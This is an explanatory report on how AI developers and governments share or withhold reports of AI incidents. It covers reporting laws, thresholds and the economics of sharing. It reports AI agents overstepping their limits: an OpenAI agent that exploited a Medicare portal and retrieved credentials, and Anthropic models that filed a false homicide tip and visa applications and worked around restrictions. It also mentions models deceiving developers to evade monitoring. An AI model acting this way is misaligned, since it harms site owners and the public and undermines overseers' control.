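# Why AI Developers and States Share or Withhold Reports of AI Incidents

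## What AI incident sharing is and who takes part

AI incident sharing is the practice of telling others about an event in which an AI system caused harm or came close to causing it. The information usually comes from a developer, an organisation that builds AI models, and may go to the person or organisation harmed, another developer, or a government. Airlines, nuclear operators and drug makers have shared reports of their own incidents for decades, because a fault in one aircraft or batch of medicine is often present in others and a prompt warning lets people elsewhere act in time. AI failures can also affect many organisations, because thousands of businesses may build on a single model and developers train their models in similar ways. A failure at one company therefore often means that others are at risk.

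Arrangements for sharing reports of AI incidents are recent and limited. Some governments require developers to report certain serious events. Elsewhere, developers largely decide whether, when and to whom to report. Reporting can lead to lawsuits, penalties or bad press, and it can show rivals something of how the company's systems work. Staying silent is also risky because the event may come out anyway. Governments face a similar choice when they learn something that another country would want to know. In 2026, a developer and a government both faced this choice over a break-in at an Australian government website, with no rule on AI incidents to guide them.

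### The Medicare portal case

In June 2026 OpenAI, the US company that makes ChatGPT, was training and testing an experimental model that it did not intend to release. The model ran without the full safeguards of the company's public products. It worked as an AI agent, a system that uses tools such as a web browser to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. OpenAI had asked it how much government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the Australian state of Victoria, and expected it to answer from published statistics. According to the company's later statement, the model had trouble finding an answer and then took steps that OpenAI had not authorised. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) includes much of that statement.

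The agent first tried and failed to reach non-public data at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Between about four and five in the morning of 19 June, Australian eastern time (18 June in the United States), it turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. This website belongs to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The agent found that it could run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It ran commands, read source code and internal files, retrieved credentials and wrote files. Australian officials said the portal holds aggregate statistics and is separate from the systems that handle individual claims (Anews, *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites*, 2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached anyone's medical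 records.

Services Australia did not notice the intrusion, and for weeks neither did OpenAI. In July, OpenAI learned that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a US firm with a widely used platform for AI research, and began reviewing billions of earlier training and evaluation runs. Its security team had recorded the Medicare event by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November. OpenAI wrote to Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the intrusion and at least 29 days after learning of it.

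OpenAI emailed the notice to an address where Services Australia takes security tips from the public, and it arrived at 2.42 am on 10 September. The agency's security staff checked that inbox once a day and read the message at 2.12 pm on 11 September, almost 36 hours after it arrived. In the email, OpenAI called the matter "a security vulnerability", recommended that the agency investigate it, offered a briefing and signed off with "Best". TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government wishing it the 'best'* found the tone hard to reconcile with the content. Analysts confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. News of the event took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute. Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent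 got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that relays reporting by The Guardian.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September, Australian time, while in New York for the UN General Assembly. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay, and that he said investigators would also ask why the government's own systems had missed the intruder. Four days later, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), admitting that it should have handled its response better and offering to help work out how developers and governments disclose such events.

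On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. He opened with an apology, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) noted that the chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to come. Kwon said OpenAI had delayed telling those affected because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. It had since learned, he said, that "it is better to inform even with partial information" and to make sure the message reaches several parts of government. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported these answers.

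Despite the wait, the notice was inaccurate. OpenAI wrote in its email of 10 September that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but in its statement of 28 September it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. A security team needs to know at once if credentials have been stolen, so that it can change them before anyone uses them.

Besides the Medicare case, OpenAI disclosed activity at four other Australian bodies, ranging from downloading public statistics to using crafted queries to extract hidden details from a state database on fire history. By October it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents involving its agents. A developer can report only the incidents it has found, and searching for them at this scale is expensive. OpenAI was then spending over $500,000 a day, and running about 7,000 dedicated processors,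 to search some 50,000 terabytes of records for more incidents.

The Australian government ordered a rapid review on the day Albanese announced the breach. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Terms of Reference* required officials to examine reporting obligations, thresholds and pathways, and whether existing offences and penalties were an adequate deterrent. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations but did not release the review. It announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify it "rapidly" of cyber incidents, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

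Recommendation 3 is that government should "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), although Albanese described the recommendations as including mandatory reporting. The government intends to bring a bill to parliament in 2027. For now, developers can choose whether to report incidents. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic both acknowledged this to the inquiry and said they would welcome a duty to report, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

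OpenAI at least disclosed the Medicare event before a journalist found the story, which it had not done shortly before, when a swarm of its agents hijacked a wiki. Fortune (2026) reported that the company confirmed the wiki incident only after Reuters had published it, and that unnamed employees spoke of pressure from executives to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. In its defence, the company said the industry has no clear standard for reporting misalignment, or AI behaviour that departs from what people intended (Citizen Digital, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*). The industry does lack such a standard, but that does not explain why OpenAI, which already had the Medicare event on file, waited to tell the agency whose server its agent had entered.

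### Incidents and near misses

Albanese himself called the direct consequences of the Medicare breach minor. Whether it was an AI incident at all therefore depends on the definition.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that sets policy standards, defined an AI incident in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, human rights and other legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. The OECD calls an event that could plausibly lead to an incident an AI hazard.

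Some definitions of "incident" include near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts both harmful events and near misses as incidents, in line with safety science practice, and notes that no definition had been generally accepted by July 2025.

The Medicare event is an incident under Wei and Heim's definition, however one judges the damage. Under the OECD's definition, someone has to argue that the intrusion into a government server, or the forensic investigation that followed, was itself a harm. That is a good argument, but a developer that preferred to stay silent could argue the opposite in good faith. This is why the reporting threshold, the rule for how serious an event must be before it has to be reported, matters so much.

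Wei and Heim also separate incidents from flaws. A flaw is an existing condition of a system that makes an incident possible. In the Medicare case, one flaw was the hole in the server, which OpenAI described in its email and Services Australia could close. The other was that the model would look for a way in when the ordinary route failed. Services Australia could not fix the second flaw, but any other company that trains agents on research tasks would want to know about it.

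### Sharing, reporting and response

People often use "information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response" interchangeably. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of six large developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), set out the differences in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026).

Information sharing is an ongoing exchange of safety-relevant knowledge among developers, governments and researchers. It runs in several directions, depends on trust, and doesn't need a particular event to trigger it. For example, a developer that learns of a new way to bypass its own safeguards might brief a government agency before anyone has used it to cause harm.

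Incident reporting means formally notifying a designated authority that a particular event has occurred. The information goes one way, usually from a company to a government, and usually because a law or an agreement requires it. The purpose is to let the authority see what is going wrong across the industry.

Incident response means containing the damage from an incident and recovering from it. The company's engineers and lawyers lead the response, often under time pressure, and may bring in outside specialists or the authorities.

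OpenAI's email to Services Australia doesn't fit any of these neatly. It was closest to response, since OpenAI was telling the owner of a server about a security hole that needed closing, but it came almost twelve weeks after the event. It was not an incident report, because Australia had no authority designated to receive one, and it was not part of a continuing exchange.

The Forum concludes that a duty to report does not create the capacity to act on reports. In the Medicare case, for example, the notice went unread for a day and a half, then took another week to reach the officials responsible for coordinating a response. A stricter deadline for OpenAI would not have shortened the time the notice went unread.

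The Forum also warns against requiring a finished analysis on a short deadline, because companies will then send unreliable reports. Kwon gave a similar reason for waiting. The credentials error suggests that reports can be unreliable even after a delay. The two concerns are compatible if the law requires only a basic notice within days and a full account later, which is roughly the lesson OpenAI says it drew.

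The Forum argues that most near misses should be shared voluntarily, because a broad duty to report them would bury serious reports under trivial ones and make companies wary of talking informally. The concern about volume is fair, but the Forum's members are the companies such a duty would bind, and a narrow duty leaves more to their discretion.

### The parties and the routes

An AI incident can involve several kinds of party. The developer is the company or group that built the model. A deployer uses the model in a product or service, as a bank does when it puts a chatbot on its website. The affected organisation is the one whose systems, customers or business are harmed. The developer's home state is the country whose laws mainly govern it, and a foreign state is any other country the incident affects. In the Medicare case, OpenAI was running its own unreleased model, so there was no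 separate deployer. Services Australia was the affected organisation, the United States was the home state and Australia was the foreign state.

A deployer, if there is one, may well see the harm first, while the developer is better placed to find the cause. Users, employees and bystanders may know things that neither company does. For this reason, Wei and Heim, who examined reporting systems in nine US industries, from dams to pharmaceuticals, argue for taking reports from many kinds of people. They cite a study's estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft were reported to the US aviation regulator. Most of the reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed, and air traffic staff added detail on many collisions that someone else had already reported.

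That evidence applies better to some AI incidents than to others. When a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, the patient, the family and the doctor may all be able to report it. When an AI agent enters and leaves a server unnoticed, the developer's logs may hold the only record that anyone will look at. Public databases cannot fill this gap. The AI Incident Database, which volunteers and other members of the public help compile, lists the Medicare breach as Incident 1707 under the date 18 June, but nobody could have learned of the breach from it until the facts were public.

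A report can take four routes:

- Company to company. A developer warns other developers, its business customers, or a firm that its agent has harmed. The members of the Frontier Model Forum have had a voluntary agreement to share safety information since March 2025.
- Company to its own government. A US developer reports to a state or federal agency, for instance under California's law on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.
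- Company to a foreign government. OpenAI's email to Services Australia took this route.
- Government to government. One state passes on to another what it has learned from a developer or found out for itself. Axios reported in September 2026 that the United States had announced a channel of this kind with China.

The routes can substitute for one another. If OpenAI had told a US agency in August, that agency could have called its Australian counterpart, and the warning would have reached people who handle such matters every day. The routes can also fail separately. OpenAI's notice reached the Australian government only because the agent happened to break into a government server. If the server had belonged to a private hospital, the hospital would have received a similar email, and the government might have heard about it only if the hospital passed it on.

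### Learning and accountability

A reporting system can serve two aims. Safety learning means finding out why something went wrong so that others can prevent a repeat. Accountability means imposing corrective orders or penalties on whoever was responsible. Wei and Heim find that a single system rarely serves both aims, because they call for opposite design choices.

In many cases the developer knows far more than anyone else about what its model did and why, so incident sharing depends on the developer's candour. If the recipient can use a report to fine the developer, the developer has a reason to keep the report vague, or to file no report at all when no outsider has noticed a near miss. Penalties therefore tend to cut off the information most needed for learning from incidents.

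An incident reporting system designed for learning encourages reports of near misses, protects the identity of those who report, collects detailed information about causes and shares the lessons with the rest of the industry. A system designed for accountability requires the company's name, focuses on actual harm, makes reporting compulsory and gives the recipient power to investigate and punish. Promising confidentiality and leniency leads to more reports with more detail, but the people harmed may never learn whom to hold responsible.

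One way to encourage reporting is to penalize companies for failing to report an incident promptly, rather than for the incident itself. Australia's planned penalties for late notification work this way. But the same set of recommendations includes a possible "failure to prevent" offence for developers that don't take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm. If parliament enacts both, a prompt report may become evidence in a prosecution, and the company's lawyers will consider that risk when advising it on whether to report.

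Leniency toward companies that report incidents may not be enough to make them report quickly. OpenAI faced no fine for late notice in August 2026, because it had no duty to notify, but it still waited four weeks. This one case doesn't show how companies generally behave, and OpenAI may have worried about its liability for the intrusion itself.

Wei and Heim suggest building separate systems, each with one aim. The US Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups, such as pilots, flight attendants and technicians, alongside its work as a regulator. It is uncertain how well this approach would work for AI. A plane crash is hard to hide, so an aviation authority can be lenient with those who report near misses and still investigate every crash. An AI agent can do serious damage without anyone outside the developer knowing, so a regulator that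 relies on voluntary reports may not know there is anything to investigate.

### Arrangements in December 2026

The arrangements below differ in who shares information with whom and in how legally binding they are. None of them required OpenAI to tell the Australian government about the Medicare portal.

| Arrangement | Who tells whom | Binding or voluntary | Parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models tell the EU's AI Office | Binding | One law across the EU's member states |
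| California's frontier AI law (SB 53) | Frontier developers tell the state's Office of Emergency Services | Binding | One state |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers tell the state government | Binding from January 2027 | One state |
| China's 2023 rules on generative AI | Service providers tell the government about illegal content | Binding | One state |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Six developers tell one another | Voluntary | Multilateral |
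| US–China channel for AI incidents | Each government tells the other | Announced in September 2026 | Bilateral |

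## Which events have to be reported

An incident reporting law requires a developer to report only the events it describes. The developer can stay silent about any other event without breaking a rule, even when a warning would have helped others. How long the developer has to report and when that period starts also matter.

### Triggers and deadlines

The EU AI Act imposes two reporting duties. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software for hiring, credit assessment or law enforcement, to report serious incidents to a national regulator. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, "without undue delay". A code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 sets fixed deadlines for developers that sign it, but those that don't sign must still report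 under Article 55.

Both duties use the Act's definition of a serious incident, which Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compare with its American counterparts. An AI system must have led, directly or indirectly, to one of these outcomes:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
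- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The code of practice also sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

California's SB 53 uses the term "critical safety incident" and has four triggers:

- Someone accesses, alters or steals the weights of a frontier model without permission, and death or bodily injury results.
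- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law sets the bar at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A model deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

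New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition. The definition in an earlier version of the act required death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or $1 billion in damage.

| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | National regulator | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | Rules for high-risk systems postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
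| EU code of practice | AI Office | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | In use; the duty behind it has applied since August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | In force since January 2026 |
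| New York, RAISE Act | State government | 72 hours | Applies from January 2027 |

All four rules count the deadline from when the developer learns of the event, not from when it happens. A developer that seldom looks for incidents can leave one unreported for months without missing a deadline. Automated monitoring doesn't fully solve this. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

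### What the EU has postponed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, the EU's first substantive amendment to the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for high-risk systems built into products will apply from 2 August 2028, according to the Portuguese law firm VdA.

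Only providers of high-risk systems have to report under Article 73, and the EU has postponed the provisions that set out the legal framework for those systems, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains. Article 73 therefore has little or nothing to apply to for now, whether or not its own start date has moved.

The duty on developers of general-purpose models still applies. The Omnibus also gives the AI Office a larger enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A frontier developer with customers in Europe and California therefore has two binding duties to consider in December 2026, one under Article 55 and one under SB 53.

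### What Anthropic disclosed in October 2026

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published a report on cases in which its Claude models had acted on live websites in ways the company had not intended. US federal, state and local agencies ran several of the sites. Anthropic attributed most of the cases to persistence, meaning that when Claude couldn't finish a task, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The company considered the real-world impact minimal. Two of the events are a good test of the reporting laws because they were embarrassing, involved public authorities, and did little visible damage.

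The first took place on 18 July. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, the model filled in the tip form, claiming to recall someone who matched "the description" near a street named on the page. The page described no suspect. The model's instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Based on the transcript, Anthropic thought the model was producing example content rather than trying to deceive anyone.

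The police site marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it. Hindustan Times reported in *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia* that Anthropic found the submission on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay unacceptable. Anderson (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* that the police had been unaware of the tip until Anthropic contacted them.

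In the other event, a test model filed one visa application in May and 19 in August through a public form on the State Department's website. Anthropic informed the department on 8 October. A department official said that nobody had processed the applications and that the model had not breached the department's systems, according to TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*, a Polish account that draws on Axios. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* noted that the applications were incomplete. Anthropic's report did not name the agencies involved, but it described an unreleased research model that submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it.

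### Would the laws have required a report?

None of the four rules appears to have required Anthropic to report either event.

- **Article 73.** The report would have gone to a national regulator in the EU. Even with the high-risk rules in force, a model filling in American web forms during a company's own test would not be a high-risk system on the European market. Neither event caused any of the listed harms.
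- **EU code of practice.** The report would have gone to the AI Office. Nobody died or suffered serious harm, and neither authority found a breach of its systems, so the deadline for cybersecurity breaches would not apply either. It is also doubtful that the duty covers a research model that the developer has not put on the market.
- **SB 53.** The report would have gone to California's Office of Emergency Services. Nobody stole weights, and neither event caused injury or catastrophic harm. The remaining trigger is about a model deceiving its developer, whereas the false tip could only have misled the police. A small model such as Haiku may also fall outside the law's definition of a frontier model, which depends on the computing power used in training.
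- **RAISE Act.** The report would have gone to the New York state government. The act wasn't yet in force, and its definition would have given the same answer as California's.

The result in Philadelphia depended partly on luck. If the tip had got past the spam filter and detectives had detained an innocent person, who was hurt during the arrest, SB 53 might have required a report, provided that submitting the form counted as a loss of control. In a European city, a lawyer could have argued that the same events infringed obligations protecting fundamental rights. A trigger based on harm makes the duty to report depend on how well the recipient's defences worked, although the developer needs to correct the same behaviour whether or not anyone is hurt.

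Anthropic would have missed only New York's deadline of 72 hours. It told the police nine days after finding the tip, which is within California's 15 days. The 72 days between the submission and its discovery would not have broken any of the deadlines.

Another case in Anthropic's report is harder to classify. Claude Mythos Preview ran into an error in a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw that let it run commands on the server, and used that flaw to finish its calculations. That looks more like a cybersecurity breach, as does the Medicare portal case. Under the code of practice, the developer would first have to decide whether the breach was "serious", and any report would go to regulators in Brussels, not to the university.

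The White House's demand was broader than any of these laws. On the day Anthropic's report came out, the government's new Super Intelligence Task Force told AI companies to report and remedy any rogue behaviour by their products. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) The visa applications prompted the demand (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). Companies also had to notify the affected parties (Ghaffary, *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*). An official said the process was "not optional" (Geo News, 2026, *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents*).

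Both of Anthropic's events would fall under that demand. But the statement included no penalties or means of enforcement, as TVN24 noted, and no one can check whether a developer reported "immediately" without knowing when the reporting period begins. A developer would also have to decide for itself which of its models' many small deviations count as incidents.

### A test for international escalation

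Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose a more systematic way to decide. Their test is for incidents that may need an international response, so it is not meant to replace national reporting laws. Assessors work through eight criteria:

1. Did AI help to cause the event? If not, they discard it.
2. Do existing rules exclude the field, as many do for military uses? If so, they discard it.
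3. Did the model assist with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone extract its weights, or did the developer lose control of it? Any of these leads to immediate escalation, before anyone has confirmed harm.
4. Does the event share a root cause with earlier incidents within a set period? If so, assessors judge them together.
5. Has a recognised type of harm occurred, and is it severe or catastrophic (level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale)?
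6. Do countries need to work together to contain the event?
7. Has permanent damage in one country affected others?
8. If the event was a near miss, did it reveal a failure that could affect other systems or countries?

The outcome is "escalate", "alert" or "discard". Escalation calls for international coordination, and an alert means that others should receive information or support.

The researchers tried the test on ten incidents. Five led to escalation, including a Chinese-linked espionage campaign that used Anthropic's coding tool. Two led to alerts. They discarded three: a suspected ricin plot in which nobody had confirmed the role of AI, the reported use of AI to select military targets, and a case in which OpenAI allegedly failed to warn the authorities about violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting. AI might have helped detect the danger in the school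 shooting case but didn't cause it, so the test gives no reason to report it, even though many people would most want a developer to report such a case.

Ten incidents is a small sample, and Gomez and colleagues accept that other assessors might reach different results. The results can depend heavily on judgement. For example, the incidents involving psychological harm and sexual deepfakes did not reach level 4 in any single category of harm on the quantified scale, but the assessors escalated both after considering the harm as a whole.

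Anthropic's two events would probably have led to alerts. They did little harm and needed no joint containment, but they revealed a failure that other developers' agents could also have. An alert would have let those developers check whether their own agents were submitting forms during tests.

### Rules that miss incidents

The test can also be used to evaluate existing laws. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado identify three legal designs that are likely to miss incidents.

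One option is to require a report only after harm is confirmed. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights becomes reportable only once it has resulted in death or bodily injury, when it may be too late to contain. The developer may see the theft without knowing what the thief does with the weights or whether anyone has been harmed, and the people who see the harm may not know that the weights were stolen.

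Under the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, a country must report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues find only one comparable trigger in the two AI laws they examined, SB 53's provision on models that deceive their developers. They propose keeping the list of such triggers short and using it where there is little time to intervene, where severe and irreversible harm is likely, and where nobody can observe both the cause and the result.

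Another weakness is judging each incident alone, because many small harms with one cause may never reach a threshold that a single large harm would pass. DORA, the EU's rules for banks and other financial firms, requires firms to add up related computer incidents with the same root cause, but SB 53 has no such provision.

The remaining design defines its threshold in legal language that a developer can't easily test. An engineer with two weeks to file a report may be unable to tell whether an event infringed "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". Gomez and Machado suggest agreeing on measurable proxies in advance. DORA is again a model, with thresholds that include effects on more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients, disruption lasting over 24 hours, and losses above €100,000.

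Numerical thresholds can also leave gaps in reporting. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a cyber breach that affects 10,000 people and causes documented psychological harm. It would fall far below California's thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion in damage. Those thresholds apply only to catastrophic risks, however. An incident that causes a single death must be reported if the death results from a loss of control or from stolen model weights.

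### Harm spread over many events or agents

Some harms have no clear beginning or end. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Hardly any of their conversations would count as an incident on its own. Thousands of users, acting separately, used xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexual images of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. Each image harmed someone, but the scale became clear only when researchers counted them.

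Adding up such events solves part of the problem. But if the harm is continuous and worldwide, a rule based on the total would require a report every day, and the reports would soon mean little. Gomez and colleagues propose a method from finance, where a bank expects a certain level of fraud and raises the alarm when losses exceed it. AI developers would agree on categories of harm, measure the rate of each continuously, and report when it rose sharply or stayed above an agreed level.

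This would make a steady but high rate of harm look normal, so someone other than the developer needs to set the starting level. Nobody can currently set it with much confidence, because OpenAI and Anthropic measure overlapping problems under different names and publish occasional studies rather than regular figures.

When several AI agents are involved, it may also be unclear who should report. In one of the ten test incidents, a coding agent researched and publicly attacked a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project. Investigators identified neither the operator nor the underlying model, so a reporting duty on "the developer" would be of little use in such a case.

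Even together, developers may lack the necessary information. A Russian network of more than 280 websites published disinformation so that AI companies would train their models on it, and an audit found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's stories 33% of the time. Intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors uncovered the wider set of Russian campaigns that the network was part of. According to Gomez and colleagues, developers would not have found the pattern by pooling their own records.

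A more basic question is whether to count repeated failures as one incident or many, which Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem. Anthropic's visa applications could be counted as one incident with one cause, two incidents in different months, or 20 incidents, one for each false submission. The choice affects any threshold based on the number of incidents and any comparison between companies.

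### Should near misses count?

A near miss reveals a weakness before anyone gets hurt, and there are usually many more near misses than accidents. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm, 18% minor or temporary harm, and less than 1% major harm. A hospital that recorded only harmful incidents would lose most of its evidence about what goes wrong. Another estimate is that there are up to 300 times as many near misses as harmful events.

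The same reasoning applies to AI agents, although the ratio for AI may be quite different and the hospital study covers only what people reported. The false murder tip did no damage, but it showed that a model told not to log in or share personal information might still send invented evidence to the police. Gomez and colleagues point out that no binding AI law requires developers to report near misses in general.

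Anthropic's disclosures give some idea of how many reports a broad duty could produce, which is the concern behind the Frontier Model Forum's argument against one. They describe several models that used free link-shortening services to get around limits on the length of web addresses. Those limits exist partly to block attacks, so each use could count as a near miss. If an authority received a notice every time, it might take longer to find a serious report, such as the one about a murder investigation.

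The Forum also argues that companies will interpret open-ended definitions differently, which makes their reports hard to compare. This is a good argument against vague rules, but a rule can be broad without being vague. For example, a law could require a report whenever an AI agent submits an unauthorised form to a public authority. That would cover many near misses, and companies would have little doubt about what it meant.

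Wei and Heim also warn against thresholds so low that reports overwhelm the system. They favour near-miss channels that don't punish those who report. Such channels are usually voluntary, so a developer can leave out the most embarrassing cases. A duty to report only near misses that reveal a failure other developers might share would limit the number of reports, but it would require the developer to judge what its competitors' models are likely to do.

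### How companies have used unclear rules

Wei and Heim conclude that vague reporting thresholds let companies avoid their obligations and make it harder to learn from failures. They cite the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which did not make clear which documents about safety defects car makers had to hand over. During its investigations, some manufacturers denied that defects existed or gave confusing and misleading answers to its requests. Others accepted that there was a problem but denied that it was related to safety. One manufacturer later voluntarily recalled vehicles for the issues the regulator had identified.

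Developers could similarly dispute whether the AI laws require them to report an event. A developer could accept that its agent entered a server but deny that the breach was serious, or accept that a model ignored instructions but deny that anyone lost control of it. The developer often holds the only detailed record, so a regulator might struggle to prove otherwise.

A clearly worded rule can still leave out events that should be reported. Some US states required companies to report data breaches but exempted encrypted data, which is normally useless to a thief. Companies then failed to report breaches in which the thief had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell 13.1% in states that closed this loophole, according to a study that Wei and Heim cite.

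An exemption in SB 53 could cause similar trouble. A model's deception of its developer doesn't have to be reported if it occurs in an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour. The exemption is sensible because developers would otherwise have to report successful safety tests. But the developer designs the evaluation and keeps the record of its purpose, so a regulator that doubted that the exemption applied would need to see documents written before the test.

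## What a developer gains by reporting, and why it may leave reporting to others

The reporting laws cover so few events that a developer usually decides for itself whether to tell anyone about an incident. A standard argument in economics treats a warning about an AI failure as a public good, meaning that anyone can use it without paying and one company's use leaves no less for others. The argument predicts that developers will report too little, even if every developer would benefit from all of them reporting.

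### The public-good argument

The argument has four premises:

1. A report costs its author something.
2. Most of the benefit goes to others.
3. Companies that never report can use the warning too.
4. Each company weighs only its own costs and benefits.

Companies will therefore report less than would be best for them as a group. Some will free ride, using others' reports while contributing little themselves.

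Reporting takes staff time. According to MIT's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, even experienced researchers often don't know where to send a report of an AI flaw, and they have to pass it on to other developers themselves. A bigger drawback is that the information may leak. Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, give two examples involving CERT, a government-supported US centre that collects reports of computer security problems. In January 2003 the security firm NGSS cut its ties with CERT, claiming that the centre had passed NGSS's reports to potential competitors. In the other example, a hacker intercepted CERT documents and posted details of a flaw in a Sun Microsystems product to a public mailing list.

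The second premise is plausible because a developer that finds a fault in its own model can fix it without telling anyone. A report mostly helps other companies that have not yet found the same fault in their models. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs expects reports of near misses to be the most valuable, because an agent that probes a boundary and fails never makes the news (Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). Near misses are also the easiest events for a company to keep to itself.

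Public incident databases are consistent with this argument. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, examined two and found that neither offered any incentive to report. By May 2024, four named people had submitted about half of the 657 incidents in the AI Incident Database. Wei and Heim point out that most of its top contributors come from civil society, so outsiders, working largely from press coverage, have done much of the reporting.

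### Two models of shared security information

Economists studied a similar problem after the US government began encouraging companies to form information sharing and analysis centres in 1998. In these centres, firms in the same industry tell one another about computer break-ins and how to prevent them.

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled two firms that each decide how much to spend on security. A firm chooses its spending, x, to make the following total as small as possible:

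P(x, y) × L + x

L is the loss from a breach and P is the probability of one. The firm's own spending lowers P, and so does y, the part of the other firm's spending that benefits the first firm through sharing. If the other firm spends 8 and shares a quarter of what it learns, y is 2.

In the simplest version, shared knowledge is a perfect substitute for a firm's own spending. Suppose two firms would each spend 10 on security without sharing. If each shares half of what it learns, each spends only 6.67, because it gets the equivalent of another 3.33 from its partner. Both firms are as secure as before, at two-thirds of the cost.

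When shared knowledge is an imperfect substitute for a firm's own spending, sharing can raise or lower its security. In one of the paper's examples, security improves even though the firm spends less. In another, the firm cuts its spending from 1.70 to 1.56 and its chance of a breach rises slightly, from 0.185% to 0.194%. Sharing lowers the firm's expected total cost in both examples.

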